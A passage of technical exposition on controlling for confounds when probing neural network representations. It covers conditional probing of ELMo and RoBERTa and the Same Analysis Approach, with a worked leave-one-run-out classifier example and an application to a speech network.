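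Hewitt and colleagues measure performance by how much probability a probe assigns to the correct label. The difference then estimates how much information the activations add, counting only information that a probe of the chosen type can use. This restriction matters because an encrypted document technically contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a simple probe can't extract it.

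They tested ELMo, a recurrent language model, using its context-free word vectors as the baseline. These are the results for two linguistic properties, in bits:

| Property | Ordinary comparison, layer 1 | Ordinary comparison, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

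In the ordinary comparison, the second layer appears to have lost a fifth of the first layer's advantage for parts of speech, but about half of this loss is information that the word vectors already contain. RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, showed a similar pattern for parts of speech, but conditioning made no difference to its results for names and sentiment.

For the speech network, the baseline could contain the image features and a list of the words in the caption. The probe would then test whether the activations help to predict a sound once the picture and the words are known. But if the list identifies every word, it already determines most of the phonemes, so the activations can add little. Holding out whole words from training would help, because the probe could not have learned their pronunciation from the list.

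Conditional probing suits properties that have a label for each word or caption, while RSA is easier to use for whole phoneme strings or syntax trees. With either method, poor image features leave some visual confounding in place.

### Running the same analysis on the confounder

Any of these controls can fail in unexpected ways. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) recommends checking for this by running the complete analysis on the confounder instead of the real data, to see whether it produces a result.

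Their example is an experiment that measures two conditions, A and B, once in each of four runs. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so the order is balanced. The measurement is always 10 for the first trial in a run and 20 for the second. A and B therefore have the same average, and a $t$-test correctly finds no difference. But a classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets every trial wrong.

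This happens because leaving out one run upsets the balance. If A came first in the omitted run, it came second in two of the three training runs. Its training average is 16.7, compared with 13.3 for B. The classifier therefore learns that A has higher values, although A has the lower value in the omitted run.

Running the classifier on trial order alone also gives 0% accuracy, which identifies trial order as the cause. A $t$-test on trial order would have missed this, so the check must use the same method as the main analysis. Leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, gives the expected 50%.

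For the speech network, the analyst can replace each caption's activations with vectors that contain only information about the picture. It is better to take these vectors from a second image network, because reusing the control's image features would make the partial R² zero by construction. Suppose the two sets of visual similarities correlate at 0.70 with each other and at 0.40 with phoneme similarity. The partial correlation would be 0.18, even though the replacement vectors contain no information about sound. The analyst should therefore compare the real layer's partial correlation, 0.355 in the worked example, with about 0.18 instead of zero.

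Görgen and colleagues also recommend running the analysis on data that should give a positive result and on random data that should give none. For the first, the analyst could use the counts of each phoneme in a caption. If these scored close to zero after the control for visual similarity, the analysis could not detect phonology even in a layer that encoded it. If a confounder has a single value per caption, such as length, the analyst first has to turn each value into a vector, because the cosine of two positive numbers is always 1. Captions of similar length should get similar vectors.
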